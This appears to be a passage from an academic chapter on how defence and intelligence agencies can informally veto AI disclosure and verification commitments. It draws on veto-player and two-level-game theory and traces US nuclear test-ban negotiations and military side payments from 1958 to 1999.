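# Defence and intelligence agencies as veto players on AI transparency and verification

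## Veto players, bureaucratic politics and the cost of being inspected

Rules on artificial intelligence (AI) often depend on disclosure to outsiders. A domestic law may require a developer or a public body to disclose what its systems can do. Under an international agreement, a state may have to admit foreign inspectors, or give up certain military uses and let other states verify that it has done so. Defence ministries and intelligence agencies hold many of the secrets that such rules would expose, and governments usually consult them before accepting binding commitments.

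A leader may therefore sincerely endorse openness about AI while the state offers very little of it. As the policy is drafted into law, a disclosure duty can gain a carve-out, a clause that exempts certain bodies, systems or uses, and planned inspections can be reduced to questionnaires. The defence and intelligence agencies may have got their way, but a government with no internal disagreement might have refused the same inspections, because inspectors learn things that help an enemy. Both explanations lead to much the same outcome, and most of the difficulty in this subject lies in telling them apart. The concepts for doing so come from political scientists who developed them to explain legislatures, summits and arms control.

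### Who holds a veto

In George Tsebelis's standard definition, a veto player is an individual or collective actor whose agreement a government needs to change existing policy. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, distinguished institutional veto players, such as a president or a chamber of parliament, from partisan ones, the parties in a governing coalition. Every veto player prefers some set of outcomes to the status quo, and only an outcome in all of those sets can replace it. Adding a veto player shrinks the overlap between the sets or leaves it unchanged, and greater distance between the players tends to shrink it. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, called the result policy stability, meaning that large departures from the status quo become impossible, whether or not the status quo is any good.

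A defence ministry is not a veto player by Tsebelis's definition, because he counts an institution only if it has formal veto power. He treats Britain as having one chamber because its upper house can only delay legislation, and he excludes the French president despite the powers of the office. A defence ministry has a weaker claim than either, since the president or party leader chooses the minister, can dismiss the minister, and can sign an agreement over the ministry's objections.

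A page later, though, Tsebelis lists actors who block things anyway. The army may be one in some societies. An individual in a sensitive post may be another, such as the chair of the US Senate's armed services committee, who had blocked President Bush's nomination of John Tower and obstructed President Clinton over gay people in the military. Tsebelis calls such cases idiosyncratic and leaves them out when he compares whole political systems, because he assumes they cancel out across many issues and long periods. He adds that anyone doing a case study has to identify all of them. Inspection of military AI is a very narrow issue, and a few agencies care about it far more than anybody else does, so there is little reason to expect the effects of such actors to cancel out.

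An informal veto is the power of an agency with no constitutional veto to stop or severely weaken a policy by other means. Tsebelis's theory suggests where to expect one. Where the formal veto players are many and far apart in their preferences, as in the United States, they struggle to pass a law correcting an official's reading of an earlier one, so officials become more independent. Where a single party governs, as it usually does in Britain, correction is easy. An American agency that reads a disclosure duty narrowly should therefore run less risk of being overruled by new legislation than a British agency that does the same. But the British agency might still persuade the governing party to accept its reading.

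### Four routes to an informal veto

An agency without a vote can still have much of the effect of a vote by approving the government's position before it is released, controlling classified information, testifying to the people who ratify an agreement, or running its implementation.

Interagency clearance requires each affected agency to approve a government position before anyone presents it. This is useful because the people who run a facility are likely to know the consequences of a promise about it. But clearance also lets a department delete a sentence without defending the deletion to the president. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes the Law of the Sea negotiations, where the US Defense Department cared most about sea lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining. Putnam argues that if each department fixes the national position on its own issue,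 the package is almost sure to be unacceptable abroad. Departments can therefore block a treaty without any of them rejecting it as a whole. Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, argues that scholars exaggerate the power of officials, but concedes that some options never reach the president.

Classified information gives an agency a different kind of power. If only the agency knows what an inspector would find in a building, the president has to take its word about the danger or find somebody else with the clearance to look. Krasner retells a small example from the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. The US Air Force had classified the Soviet missiles on Cuba as mobile, and its commander would not guarantee that a limited air strike could destroy them all. By the time President Kennedy chose a naval blockade, the limited strike was no longer under consideration. The following week, civilian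 experts found that the missiles were not mobile. Krasner doubts that the mistake changed Kennedy's choice, since the president had other reasons to avoid a surprise attack. Still, one service's technical label had removed an option, and it took outsiders with access to the same evidence to restore it.

Testimony matters because the people who ratify an agreement seldom know the military facts. A treaty needs two-thirds of the US Senate, so thirty-four senators can stop it, and a general who tells a committee that inspections would endanger the country may need to persuade only a few of them. Putnam uses "ratification" to mean any domestic process that must endorse or implement a deal, and he counts bureaucratic agencies among the possible ratifiers. In 1930, for example, the prevailing interpretation of Japan's Meiji constitution gave the military a special role in ratifying the London Naval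 Treaty. Negotiators who expect rejection at home may also drop a proposal before any hearing takes place, leaving no veto on record.

Implementation is the last route and probably the hardest to close. During the missile crisis, Kennedy personally ordered the Navy to pull the blockade in from 800 miles to 500 to give the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev more time. Graham Allison, whose study of the crisis Krasner was reviewing, suggested that the ships did not move in. The Navy was also forcing Soviet submarines to the surface while Kennedy and his advisers did not know that it had made contact with Russian ships. All this happened while the president was spending nearly every waking hour on the crisis, and Krasner accepts that Allison is more convincing here than on how Kennedy made his choices. An inspection agreement would offer many similar openings, because someone has to decide which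 rooms, computer logs and staff it covers, and that person will probably work for the agency being inspected.

### What agencies want, and whether leaders can overrule them

These routes matter only if agencies want something different from what their leader wants. The bureaucratic politics view holds that they generally do, and that government policy results from bargaining among agencies with different interests rather than from one unified choice. Allison made this argument in *Essence of Decision* (1971), his book on the Cuban missile crisis, and Allison and Halperin's *Bureaucratic Politics* (1972) presented it as a paradigm with lessons for policy. On this view, officials defend their agency's mission, budget and autonomy, so their position on an issue depends on which agency they work for. Morton Halperin's *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (Brookings) argues that a move that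 looks to foreigners like an orchestrated attempt to influence another country may be a shaky compromise between rival offices.

Inspection affects everything on that list. Outside inspectors reduce an agency's autonomy somewhat. They may also compromise the secret sources on which its mission depends, or notice that an expensive programme does not work. An intelligence officer is held responsible for a leak, while someone else is held responsible for the failure to reach a treaty, so even an officer acting in good faith will give more weight to the leak. Putnam makes the more general point that the less a domestic group loses when there is no agreement, the fewer agreements it will accept. The officer may also be right about the leak, a possibility that writing on bureaucratic politics can make easy to forget.

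Krasner objects that the president has power over the other players. The president picks the heads of the big departments, tends to pick people with a similar outlook, and dismisses them when disagreement goes too far. The president also decides whose advice to hear, shapes agency budgets, and can give a task to a different agency. Officials also do not reliably take the position their post would predict. In 1966 and 1967 the Secretary of Defense argued for diplomacy over Vietnam, while the Secretary of State defended the prerogatives of the military. When Kennedy's committee of advisers decided to bomb an anti-aircraft site in Cuba after the loss of an American spy plane, Kennedy overrode them. On Krasner's account, agencies settle policy only where the president is not paying attention, and what the president pays attention to depends on what the president values. Krasner also had a moral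 worry. Leaders would rather look ineffectual than wicked, so it suits them to blame an unmanageable bureaucracy, which voters cannot punish.

That is persuasive on questions of war and peace, but less so on the wording of an inspection annex or the definition of an exempt system in an AI bill, since presidents have little time for such things. Krasner's argument about attention therefore leaves room for an informal veto over the details on which inspection depends. It also implies that the veto should give way once a determined leader takes up the matter. Such leaders have gentler methods too. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) places itself among studies of how even democratic leaders get round constraints at home, for example by cutting deals with other elites.

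### A blocked deal in numbers

Putnam treats a negotiation as a game on two levels, which allows the leader, the agencies and the foreign partner to be analysed together. At Level I the negotiators bargain with each other, and at Level II the constituents on each side decide whether to accept the result. Each side's win-set is the set of all Level I agreements that would get the necessary consent at home. Two governments can agree only if their win-sets overlap.

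Suppose a scale of inspection intrusiveness runs from 0, the status quo with no inspectors, to 10, where inspectors may go anywhere at any time. Each domestic actor has an ideal point on the scale and accepts any outcome at least as close to that point as 0 is. An actor with an ideal point of 3, for example, accepts anything from 0 to 6.

| Actor | Ideal | Accepts |
|---|---|---|
| President | 8 | 0 to 10 |
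| Defence ministry | 3 | 0 to 6 |
| Intelligence agency | 2 | 0 to 4 |
| Foreign partner | – | 5 to 10 |

If the president, the ministry and the intelligence agency must all consent, the home win-set runs from 0 to 4. The partner needs at least 5, so no deal is possible, even though the president would prefer any deal on the scale to none. If the president can overrule the intelligence agency, the home win-set extends to 6, and any deal from 5 to 6 becomes possible.

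Overruling the defence ministry but not the agency would achieve nothing. The ministry accepts whatever the agency accepts, so requiring its consent adds no constraint as long as the agency must also agree. Tsebelis calls this absorption. Simply counting opponents can therefore mislead, because the ministry may object most loudly in public even when the agency's refusal is the actual obstacle.

The president could also offer a side payment, which is something of value, such as money or a guaranteed programme, that an actor receives in return for consent. At 5 the agency would be 3 steps from its ideal, against 2 under the status quo, so the payment has to be worth at least one step to it. At 6 it has to be worth at least two. Beyond 6 the ministry needs a payment as well, and reaching 7 takes payments worth at least four steps in total (three for the agency, one for the ministry). Putnam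 advises judging side payments by how much they raise the chance of ratification, and in this example a bigger budget for the defence ministry would not raise the chance of reaching 5. Tsebelis leaves payments of this sort out of his theory. He says that once they are allowed, almost any outcome becomes acceptable to somebody, and systematic analysis stops. That caution seems right, because a historian who is free to assume unrecorded payments can explain any treaty.

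The deal's position between 5 and 6 depends on who writes the proposal. A president with an ideal of 8 would offer 6. If the ministry writes it and the others can only accept or reject it, the deal is 5. So an agency that has lost the argument over whether to admit inspectors may still affect what the inspectors can see.

The example assumes that everyone knows everyone else's ideal point, but in real negotiations these are much less certain. A negotiator gains from seeming constrained, and Putnam notes that it helps to be able to say "I could never get it accepted at home". A president whose true ideal is 2 can refuse 5 and blame the intelligence agency while appearing to regret it. Putnam distinguishes involuntary defection, where a leader cannot deliver because ratification fails, from voluntary defection, and warns that a negotiator may present one as the other. Leaders can also feign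 reluctance about a policy they want. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, posed as reluctant about a fiscal stimulus that he privately favoured, and let foreign pressure help him overcome opponents in his own government. Public statements, whether keen or reluctant, are therefore poor evidence of what a leader wants.

### Why a united government might refuse too

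Everything so far treats the agencies as the obstacle, but they hardly appear in the main rival explanation, given in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019). Arming is enormously expensive, with military spending of about $2.7 trillion worldwide in 2016, so two rivals who could reach the same balance of power by agreement should want to do so and save the money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman ask why a state doesn't prove that it is not cheating by letting the other side inspect.

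Arms inspections involve a transparency–security trade-off because the access that proves compliance may also reveal military weaknesses. An inspector who visits a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

They work this out in a model with a state B that might arm and a state A that watches. In each period B can pay a cost k to try for a new weapon, and the attempt succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A detects it with probability τ. That probability is low when A relies on national technical means (its own satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools) and higher when B admits inspectors. Let S be the surplus that a deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, G the advantage B would get from a successful attempt compared with being caught and punished, and δ, a number below 1, the weight both sides put on the next period. B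 will resist the temptation to cheat in secret if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the most that A can offer B for behaving, multiplied by the chance that A finds out about cheating, either because the weapon appears or because monitoring catches the failed attempt. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, less its cost. The condition sets a minimum for τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. For example, with the invented values δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, S = 1, k = 0.2 and G = 4, monitoring has to catch about 47% of failed attempts. If G rises to 6, for a more decisive weapon, monitoring has to catch 97%.

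There is also a maximum level of openness. The more B opens up, the better A would do in a war or an arms race, because A learns where to aim. Past some point, A would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the bargain. B can foresee this, so it refuses inspections. Coe and Vaynman call this maximum the security requirement. A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If inspections revealed only whether B was complying, there would be no maximum, and some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. Distrust alone therefore cannot explain the failure to reach one.

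How badly the two requirements clash depends on what inspectors have to look at and what else they would see. Large warships take years to build and are easy to recognise. Spies and newspapers could count them between the world wars, so the great powers limited them without inspections. Cyber weapons would be much harder to limit, as is anything made in a facility that also holds unrelated secrets. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that states are reluctant to restrict a technology with valuable civilian uses. Coe and Vaynman do not discuss AI, but it looks like a difficult case by their criteria because software takes up no space, can be copied in moments, and may serve civilian and military users with little change.

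There is good historical evidence that governments resist inspection to protect their own security, and Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the clearest example. The government had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The disputed sites were mostly Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which both concealed weapons programmes and protected Saddam's life. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether accepting the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime's internal security. Saddam had a strong reason of his own to obstruct the inspectors, and no agency was defying him. American officials misread the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons.

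In the early 1930s, the British Admiralty warned that inspectors would discover how far stocks of war material had dwindled, and its political head spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Exposure would embarrass Britain in front of Germany, and if France saw how little Britain had, it would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it. American officials had similar worries about what Japan might learn of their defences in the Philippines. According to a 1951 CIA report, more thorough inspection would leave less room for Soviet concealment but carry a greater risk of sensitive American disclosures.

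Coe and Vaynman address domestic politics by arguing that hawks can block a deal only because the trade-off is usually severe, so each side refuses the kind of monitoring that would satisfy the other side's hawks. Without the trade-off, the hawks lose their best argument. The scale from 0 to 10 shows the strength of Coe and Vaynman's reasoning. Even if a unified government replaced the president, the ministry and the agency, it might correctly judge that monitoring above 4 would expose its defences, while its partner could trust nothing below 5. The talks would then fail at the same place without any bureaucratic politics.

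The model's weak point is its assumption that the state knows how much a given inspection would reveal. A real cabinet has to ask the service that the inspectors would visit. Some of the most vivid British evidence comes from the Admiralty. A thin stockpile was a real military secret, but exposing it would also have embarrassed the people responsible, so the same memorandum supports both secrecy and embarrassment as explanations for resisting inspection.

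Coe and Vaynman report a Soviet episode that more strongly supports the agency-interest explanation. In the talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the political leadership concluded that its military resisted inspectors largely to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman interpret this as a state revising its estimate of the trade-off from severe to mild. That is a reasonable reading, but the first estimate was wrong because the military supplied it, as one would expect from the literature on bureaucratic politics. The two theories are more compatible than the debate between them suggests, because the trade-off sets the real limits while agencies strongly influence where everyone believes those limits are. Vaynman has since given domestic politics a bigger role, though a different one from agency resistance. According to New Books Network's summary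 of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can open the way to arms control.

### Telling agency interest from national interest

The outcome alone does not show whether an agency is protecting itself or speaking for the country. Its stated reasons do not show this either, because an agency will talk about secrets whether its motive is selfish or good.

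Open disagreement among agencies is the easiest evidence to find, though it is fairly weak. If the foreign ministry, the defence ministry and the intelligence service have seen the same facts and still divide according to which of them would host the inspectors, a single national judgement looks doubtful. But agencies can honestly disagree about a risk, and the one that would host the inspectors may know more about it. A government may also let the disagreement show because a visible hardliner at home helps its negotiators abroad.

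A change of position after the leader intervenes is stronger evidence, but only if the inspections on offer stayed the same. If a president looks into the matter, overrules the agency and accepts terms that the government had called intolerable a month earlier, then either the danger was overstated or the president is being reckless, and later events may show which. If the terms changed in the meantime, the reversal proves little, because managed access (inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets) would win over a united government as readily as a divided one. The terms did change in the Soviet case. While Soviet leaders were losing faith in their military's objections, the United States was cutting its proposal from inspections anywhere at any time to access at a single production facility.

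When an agency consents to inspection after a side payment, what it received can be the best evidence of why it objected. If an agency calls inspection a grave danger but drops its objection in return for a larger budget, the objection cannot have rested on exposure alone, because the inspectors will still see everything they would have seen before. But even a perfectly united government would insist on a programme that offsets the military loss, such as new defences for a site whose layout the inspectors will learn. This is why the safeguards that military leaders obtained in return for accepting limits on nuclear tests are hard to classify.

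Agencies hold many of the documents that would show whether they blocked inspections, and they release them decades later or never. If everybody takes an agency's opposition for granted, the agency may never have to voice it. The archive then shows only that a leader did not ask for inspections, as it would if the leader had never wanted them.

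## Nuclear test bans and the price of military consent, 1958–1999

American archives hold unusually open records of one long dispute of this kind, over a comprehensive test ban, a treaty forbidding all nuclear explosions, including those underground. Burr (2010) observes in *The Test Ban Challenge* that most presidents since Eisenhower have sought such a ban, though some only rhetorically. Nuclear weapons designers mostly opposed it, and so did the officers who planned for the weapons' use, though neither group had a vote on a treaty. The designers worked at Los Alamos and Livermore, laboratories that belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and later to the Energy Department. The officers spoke through the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, who advise the president and testify to Congress.

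### Earthquakes and hidden explosions

Eisenhower wanted to halt testing, but for years he was reluctant to go against the AEC. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, and senior Pentagon officials thought testing was necessary to stay ahead of the Soviet Union (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). Eisenhower became less reluctant in 1958, after he had brought science advisers into the White House. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported that monitoring stations, on-site inspections and overflights could verify a ban, though underground tests would be hard to detect. The panel also found that the United States would be ahead in nearly every weight class of weapon when a ban began.

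That summer, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower announced a one-year moratorium. Strauss himself recorded that the president told him the AEC's position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future".

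So Eisenhower could overrule the agencies on whether to pause American tests, but he depended on them much more to find out whether the Soviet Union was testing. On a seismometer, a small underground explosion can look like a small earthquake. Edward Teller, Livermore's director, argued that a cheating country could make detection harder by muffling the explosion, so that perhaps only a tenth of the usual energy passed into the ground. If so, a 20-kiloton bomb would shake the ground like a 2-kiloton one, too weakly for the Geneva posts to detect reliably. Carson Mark of Los Alamos disagreed, so the laboratories did not have a single view. Teller also wanted any treaty to permit tests too small for monitors to detect, and Livermore was especially interested in developing small weapons. He may well have believed his argument, but it also protected his laboratory's work.

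New data then seemed to support Teller's position. In late 1958 the Air Force office that tracked foreign nuclear tests analysed Hardtack II, a series of American underground explosions. Its preliminary analysis found that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought, and that earthquakes of the relevant size were more common. The White House announced the main findings in January 1959. Soviet diplomats called the announcement a diversion, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles worried that they would see it as a breach of faith.

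The Air Force had overestimated the frequency of small Soviet earthquakes "by a significant factor". The Soviet side had rightly challenged the numbers, and some Air Force scientists also had doubts, but the work was so classified that several years passed before a re-evaluation exposed the error. Burr and Montford give no indication that anyone falsified the figures. Secrecy was enough to leave the error uncorrected through the years when it did most damage to the talks, and the error favoured the position of the agencies that kept the work secret.

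John McCone, who had succeeded Strauss at the AEC, used the new data to press for a ban on atmospheric tests alone. Dulles told him in January that this was politically impossible, because the Russians could walk out and leave the United States with all the blame. By April, Eisenhower was offering something close to it, as much because of the Soviet demand for a veto over inspections as because of McCone. Moscow rejected the offer, but the AEC's fallback remained an option in the negotiations until 1963.

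The arguments over seismology reflected a disagreement about how good detection had to be. Christian Herter, who succeeded John Foster Dulles, was willing to accept an "imperfect" system that would catch enough cheating to discourage it. McCone called this a new concept, but two State Department officials replied that it had guided the talks from the start. Conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad system, which no amount of research was likely to provide. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, was fairly optimistic that intelligence could help find violations, while the Pentagon's Thomas Gates was less sure.

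Later evidence has mostly favoured the optimists about detection. Burr and Montford write that by 2003 monitors could detect tests above one kiloton in any environment with high probability. Burr cites a National Academy of Sciences finding that clandestine tests would bring minor benefits and a substantial risk of discovery. Teller's argument still holds for very small explosions, and it mattered again when the United States proposed to ban those too.

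### Seven inspections or three

The negotiators turned all this into a number of inspections per year. In the early 1960s the standard American figure was 20, based on sampling a fifth of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such events a year. If inspectors chose events at random and always recognised a test site, they would have a 20% chance of catching a single secret test and a 67% chance of catching at least one of five. The earthquake error mattered because it raised the number of inspections needed for the same odds. Had the true number of events been 50, ten inspections would have been enough.

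The Soviet Union usually offered three on-site inspections a year. In late 1961 it withdrew that offer and insisted on national technical means, then returned to two or three at the end of 1962. The United States lowered its demand to between eight and ten. On 1 April 1963 the United States and Britain proposed seven, according to *Comprehensive Test Ban*, a later background paper by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA). Kennedy was privately willing to accept six or even five if the two sides could agree on how inspections would work. They agreed on neither the number nor the procedures, so they were further apart than the well-known gap between seven and three suggests.

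In June 1963 the Joint Chiefs told the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that a comprehensive ban would be incompatible with national security unless it had adequate on-site verification and allowed testing below the level that monitors could detect. They also wanted superiority in all areas of nuclear weapons technology, which they said required testing "in all environments". No number of inspections would have satisfied that demand. Burr and Montford judge that hostile testimony from the Chiefs would have doomed a treaty in the Senate. A treaty with Kennedy's five inspections may therefore have been impossible to ratify, even though McNamara argued that the country would run greater risks without a treaty than with one.

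The Soviet refusal can be explained without the American military, though. Nikita Khrushchev complained that Western scientists wanted to bring spies into the country, and he described the transparency–security trade-off in his memoirs when he wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower had also seen inspection as a way of getting "qualified observers" into a closed society. Even if the Chiefs had kept quiet, Kennedy might have come down to five inspections and Khrushchev might still have refused to go above three.

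According to the Arms Control Association, on 2 July 1963 Khrushchev dropped his insistence on a comprehensive ban and proposed a treaty covering the atmosphere, space and the oceans, which he said was feasible because it raised no question of inspections. Two weeks later the Joint Chiefs made the same point to McNamara in a memorandum, published by the State Department's historians as *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16*. If underground tests stayed legal, they wrote, on-site verification was "no longer applicable". The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. It ended their atmospheric tests, whose fallout had alarmed the public, but let both superpowers' weapons designers keep testing underground.

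### What the Chiefs obtained in 1963

The Chiefs did not welcome even this treaty at first. In their July memorandum, they called it "militarily disadvantageous" and said that only overriding nonmilitary considerations could justify it. They argued that the Soviet Union was probably ahead in very large bombs and that a ban would freeze that lead. They also argued that a ban would prevent the United States from studying whether its missile silos could survive a nuclear attack, and that secret Soviet tests could bring progress that Americans could not match.

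Kennedy took the opposition seriously. The Acronym Institute (2007) reports on a tape of 9 July on which he discusses it, and the coming fight in Congress, with McNamara and the Chiefs' chairman, Maxwell Taylor. By 12 August the Chiefs had changed sides. Their statement, in the Office of the Historian's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*, accepts the treaty's risks "if adequate safeguards are established". It lists four:

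- comprehensive, aggressive and continuing underground tests
- modern weapons laboratories, with programmes that would attract and keep good scientists
- the facilities to resume atmospheric testing promptly
- better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity

These count as side payments because the Chiefs made their consent depend on them and because none altered what the treaty prohibited. Their consent was valuable because, although the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, the treaty would have failed if fifteen senators had changed sides.

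The Chiefs gave other reasons for changing their minds, and these deserve some weight. They wrote that the treaty might widen the split between the Soviet Union and China and slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and that such gains offset the technological losses. The final text also met one of their July conditions by including a simple withdrawal clause with 90 days' notice. But their estimate of the danger from cheating changed too. After warning in July that secret tests might yield unmatched Soviet progress, they described the likely gains in August as "a relatively minor factor", provided the country maintained the safeguards. The technical facts had not changed in those four weeks, so either the July memorandum had described the worst case, or the Chiefs judged the risk more leniently once they had a safeguards programme to offset it.

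A united government would have wanted some of the safeguards anyway. Better detection helps catch cheating, and readiness to resume atmospheric tests is a sensible precaution against a sudden Soviet withdrawal. The underground testing programme, part of what Kennedy gave the Chiefs in return for their support, is harder to explain this way because the original treaty was supposed to stop such tests. The Chiefs had a military argument for the programme, since the Soviet Union would also be testing underground and might catch up in small weapons. But supporters of a test ban had hoped to slow the arms race, and Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped both superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine.

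The concessions that won military consent also helped preserve the institutions that would oppose the next treaty. Under President Johnson, the Pentagon resisted a full test ban especially strongly because a ban would have hindered work on missiles carrying several warheads. The Joint Chiefs still doubted that the United States could detect suspicious events without inspectors, while the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) had more confidence in American intelligence. When ACDA's director suggested limiting only the larger underground tests, the Atomic Energy Commission objected that even this would "impose serious inhibitions" on its programme, and Johnson never seriously considered the proposal.

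### The laboratory directors and Carter

Jimmy Carter wanted a full ban, and by late 1977 Soviet concessions were making one easier to reach. Leonid Brezhnev agreed to suspend the "peaceful" explosions that Soviet engineers used in construction projects, and his negotiators were moving towards the American position on seismic stations and inspection procedures. The old argument about detection was losing force, and Kincade, in *Banning nuclear tests*, describes a shift in the debate from whether anyone could verify a ban to whether American weapons would stay reliable under one. The Joint Chiefs, who had opposed a ban since March 1977 according to their own *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980), used both arguments.

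The reliability argument is serious. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, explained it to Zbigniew Brzezinski in the *Memorandum from Secretary of Defense Brown to the President's Assistant*. Designers tested each weapon repeatedly during development, starting at low yields and working up to a full explosion. Inspectors then checked stockpiled weapons for faults, and expert teams who knew the earlier test results decided how to fix them. Those teams stayed competent by taking part in new tests. Under a permanent ban, the warheads would age while the people with test experience retired. Only people at the laboratories were well placed to judge how soon this would affect reliability.

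In April 1978 Carter told the British prime minister, James Callaghan, that nobody had brought the question to him. The *Memorandum of Conversation* records him adding that James Schlesinger, the energy secretary, was concerned, but that Brown was willing to give up explosive tests while the treaty lasted. Within weeks the issue dominated the policy. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee* shows Carter's senior advisers discussing a British idea, a treaty of limited duration, which everyone except the Joint Chiefs could support. General David Jones, speaking for the Chiefs, cited the laboratory directors' opinion that they could not keep adequate confidence in the stockpile without testing. He then conceded that the directors had been talking about a permanent treaty, which the meeting was no longer considering.

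Carter settled on a five-year test ban. Schlesinger, the Chiefs and the laboratory directors complained that nobody had consulted them, and Burr credits their objections with cutting the term to three years and securing permission for small experiments. *Memorandum From Secretary of Energy Schlesinger to the President's Assistant*, which forwarded the directors' views, calls three years "clearly preferable".

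Harold Agnew of Los Alamos later claimed that he and Roger Batzel of Livermore had persuaded President Carter not to introduce the test ban he had been planning. Both men had testified at U.S. Senate hearings in 1977 on earlier testing treaties. In an interview with Mulkin in *The View from San Diego*, Agnew says that Schlesinger got them almost two hours with the president and that they "turned Carter around". As evidence, he cites the many enemies they made on the other side.

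The documents support only part of this. Brzezinski's *Draft Presidential Directive/NSC* from mid-1978, on which Carter wrote "ok. J", keeps the test ban but limits it to three years. It permits experiments below a hundred pounds of explosive yield. The Chiefs and the Energy Department lost on that point, having wanted three to five kilotons, at least 60,000 times as much. In September, after Brown and Schlesinger had raised further doubts, Carter still told Brzezinski that he was inclined to go ahead with a three-year treaty. But the SALT II agreement on long-range missiles was more urgent for him, and several of his advisers feared that a fight over testing would lose him votes for it. The test-ban negotiator Herbert York said that "all was lost" after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

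Agnew was right that the laboratories had mattered, but their main success was in the detailed terms of the ban. Under a permanent treaty, anyone who wanted to resume testing would have to make the case for it. Carter's directive instead called for a treaty that would expire automatically, with the president announcing in advance that he intended to resume testing unless studies showed that it was unnecessary. Those studies would presumably have relied on the laboratories. Any replacement treaty would need another two-thirds vote in the Senate. Brown had pointed out in May that such a plan would shift the burden of proof to those who favoured extending the ban.

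Gaining military consent also involved more testing. A later memorandum, published by the Office of the Historian, recommends that Carter raise the American rate from 10–12 tests a year to about 20, with priority for work that would prepare the country for a test ban.

### Zero yield and the vote of 1999

The United States stopped testing in 1992, and by 1995 Bill Clinton had to decide how complete a permanent ban should be. Pentagon officials wanted to allow explosions of up to several hundred tons. A panel of JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, concluded that the country could have high confidence in its existing warheads without such tests. On 11 August 1995 Clinton announced that he would seek a zero-yield treaty, which would forbid nuclear explosions of any size.

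Clinton attached conditions much like those of 1963, but with a programme called stockpile stewardship in place of underground tests. The laboratories examine ageing warheads, replace parts, simulate explosions on supercomputers and study the physics with powerful lasers. The programme was then estimated to cost about $4.5 billion a year. Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, had suggested a modest version of it in 1978. Clinton also promised that he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if his defence and energy secretaries, advised by the laboratory directors, could no longer certify an essential type of weapon. This gave the directors' opinion a regular place in American policy, whereas Agnew had needed Schlesinger's help to deliver his.

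Stewardship was certainly a side payment, but a better one than the underground programme of 1963, because it compensated the laboratories for the tests they were giving up without requiring more explosions. Even a president who faced no bureaucratic opposition would have needed a way to maintain the warheads without testing, and might have bought much the same programme for less. Nobody can now say how much of the $4.5 billion went to winning consent for the ban rather than to maintaining the warheads.

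It did win over the Joint Chiefs, who backed the treaty that Clinton signed in 1996. Their chairman, General Hugh Shelton, testified for it in October 1999. The three laboratory directors, who now included the head of Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of warheads, were more guarded. They told the Senate Armed Services Committee that stewardship was promising but that they could not guarantee its success. Paul Robinson of Sandia, the most doubtful, said that nothing fully replaced testing a complete weapon. Burr describes the laboratories' support as "lukewarm" at best. The directors' caution may have reflected scientific care about an unfinished programme or a wish to keep Congress funding it.

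The Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October by 51 votes to 48, leaving it 19 short of the 67 it needed. All but four of the 55 Republicans voted against it, and no Democrat did. Republican conservatives, notably Jesse Helms, had forced the vote before the administration had made a serious case for the treaty. If the Chiefs' consent decided such votes, the result should have resembled 1963. But Kennedy had treated his treaty as a bipartisan matter and lobbied doubtful Republicans. Clinton had no time to do the same, even if Republicans would have listened. Party politics explains the timing of the defeat and most of its size.

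The testimony still helped the treaty's opponents. Ratification always depended on a sizeable number of Republicans, and some who normally supported arms control needed a reason to vote no that was not about Clinton. Richard Lugar, one of the most respected of them, mentioned doubts about stewardship as well as verification. Enthusiastic directors might have won over a few senators like him, but it is hard to believe they would have won the nineteen more votes that ratification needed.

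Later evidence about the warheads favours the treaty's supporters. Burr cites a JASON report which found that the warheads could last for decades with proper care, and by 2010 the United States had gone eighteen years without a test. Agnew and Batzel may still have been right about 1978, because much of the later confidence comes from computers and experiments that they did not have and that Clinton's bargain funded. In 2010 the laboratories were still raising questions about the programmes that keep the warheads reliable.

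## Inspections for missiles, chemical weapons and biological weapons, 1984–2001

By 1987 American negotiators had been proposing on-site inspections to Moscow for more than thirty years, as Harahan (1993) recounts in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*. Soviet leaders had usually refused or, as in the test-ban talks, offered a few visits a year. American agencies therefore seldom had to think about Soviet inspectors entering their own buildings. That changed when Mikhail Gorbachev's government began to accept the American proposals.

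### The American reversal of 1987

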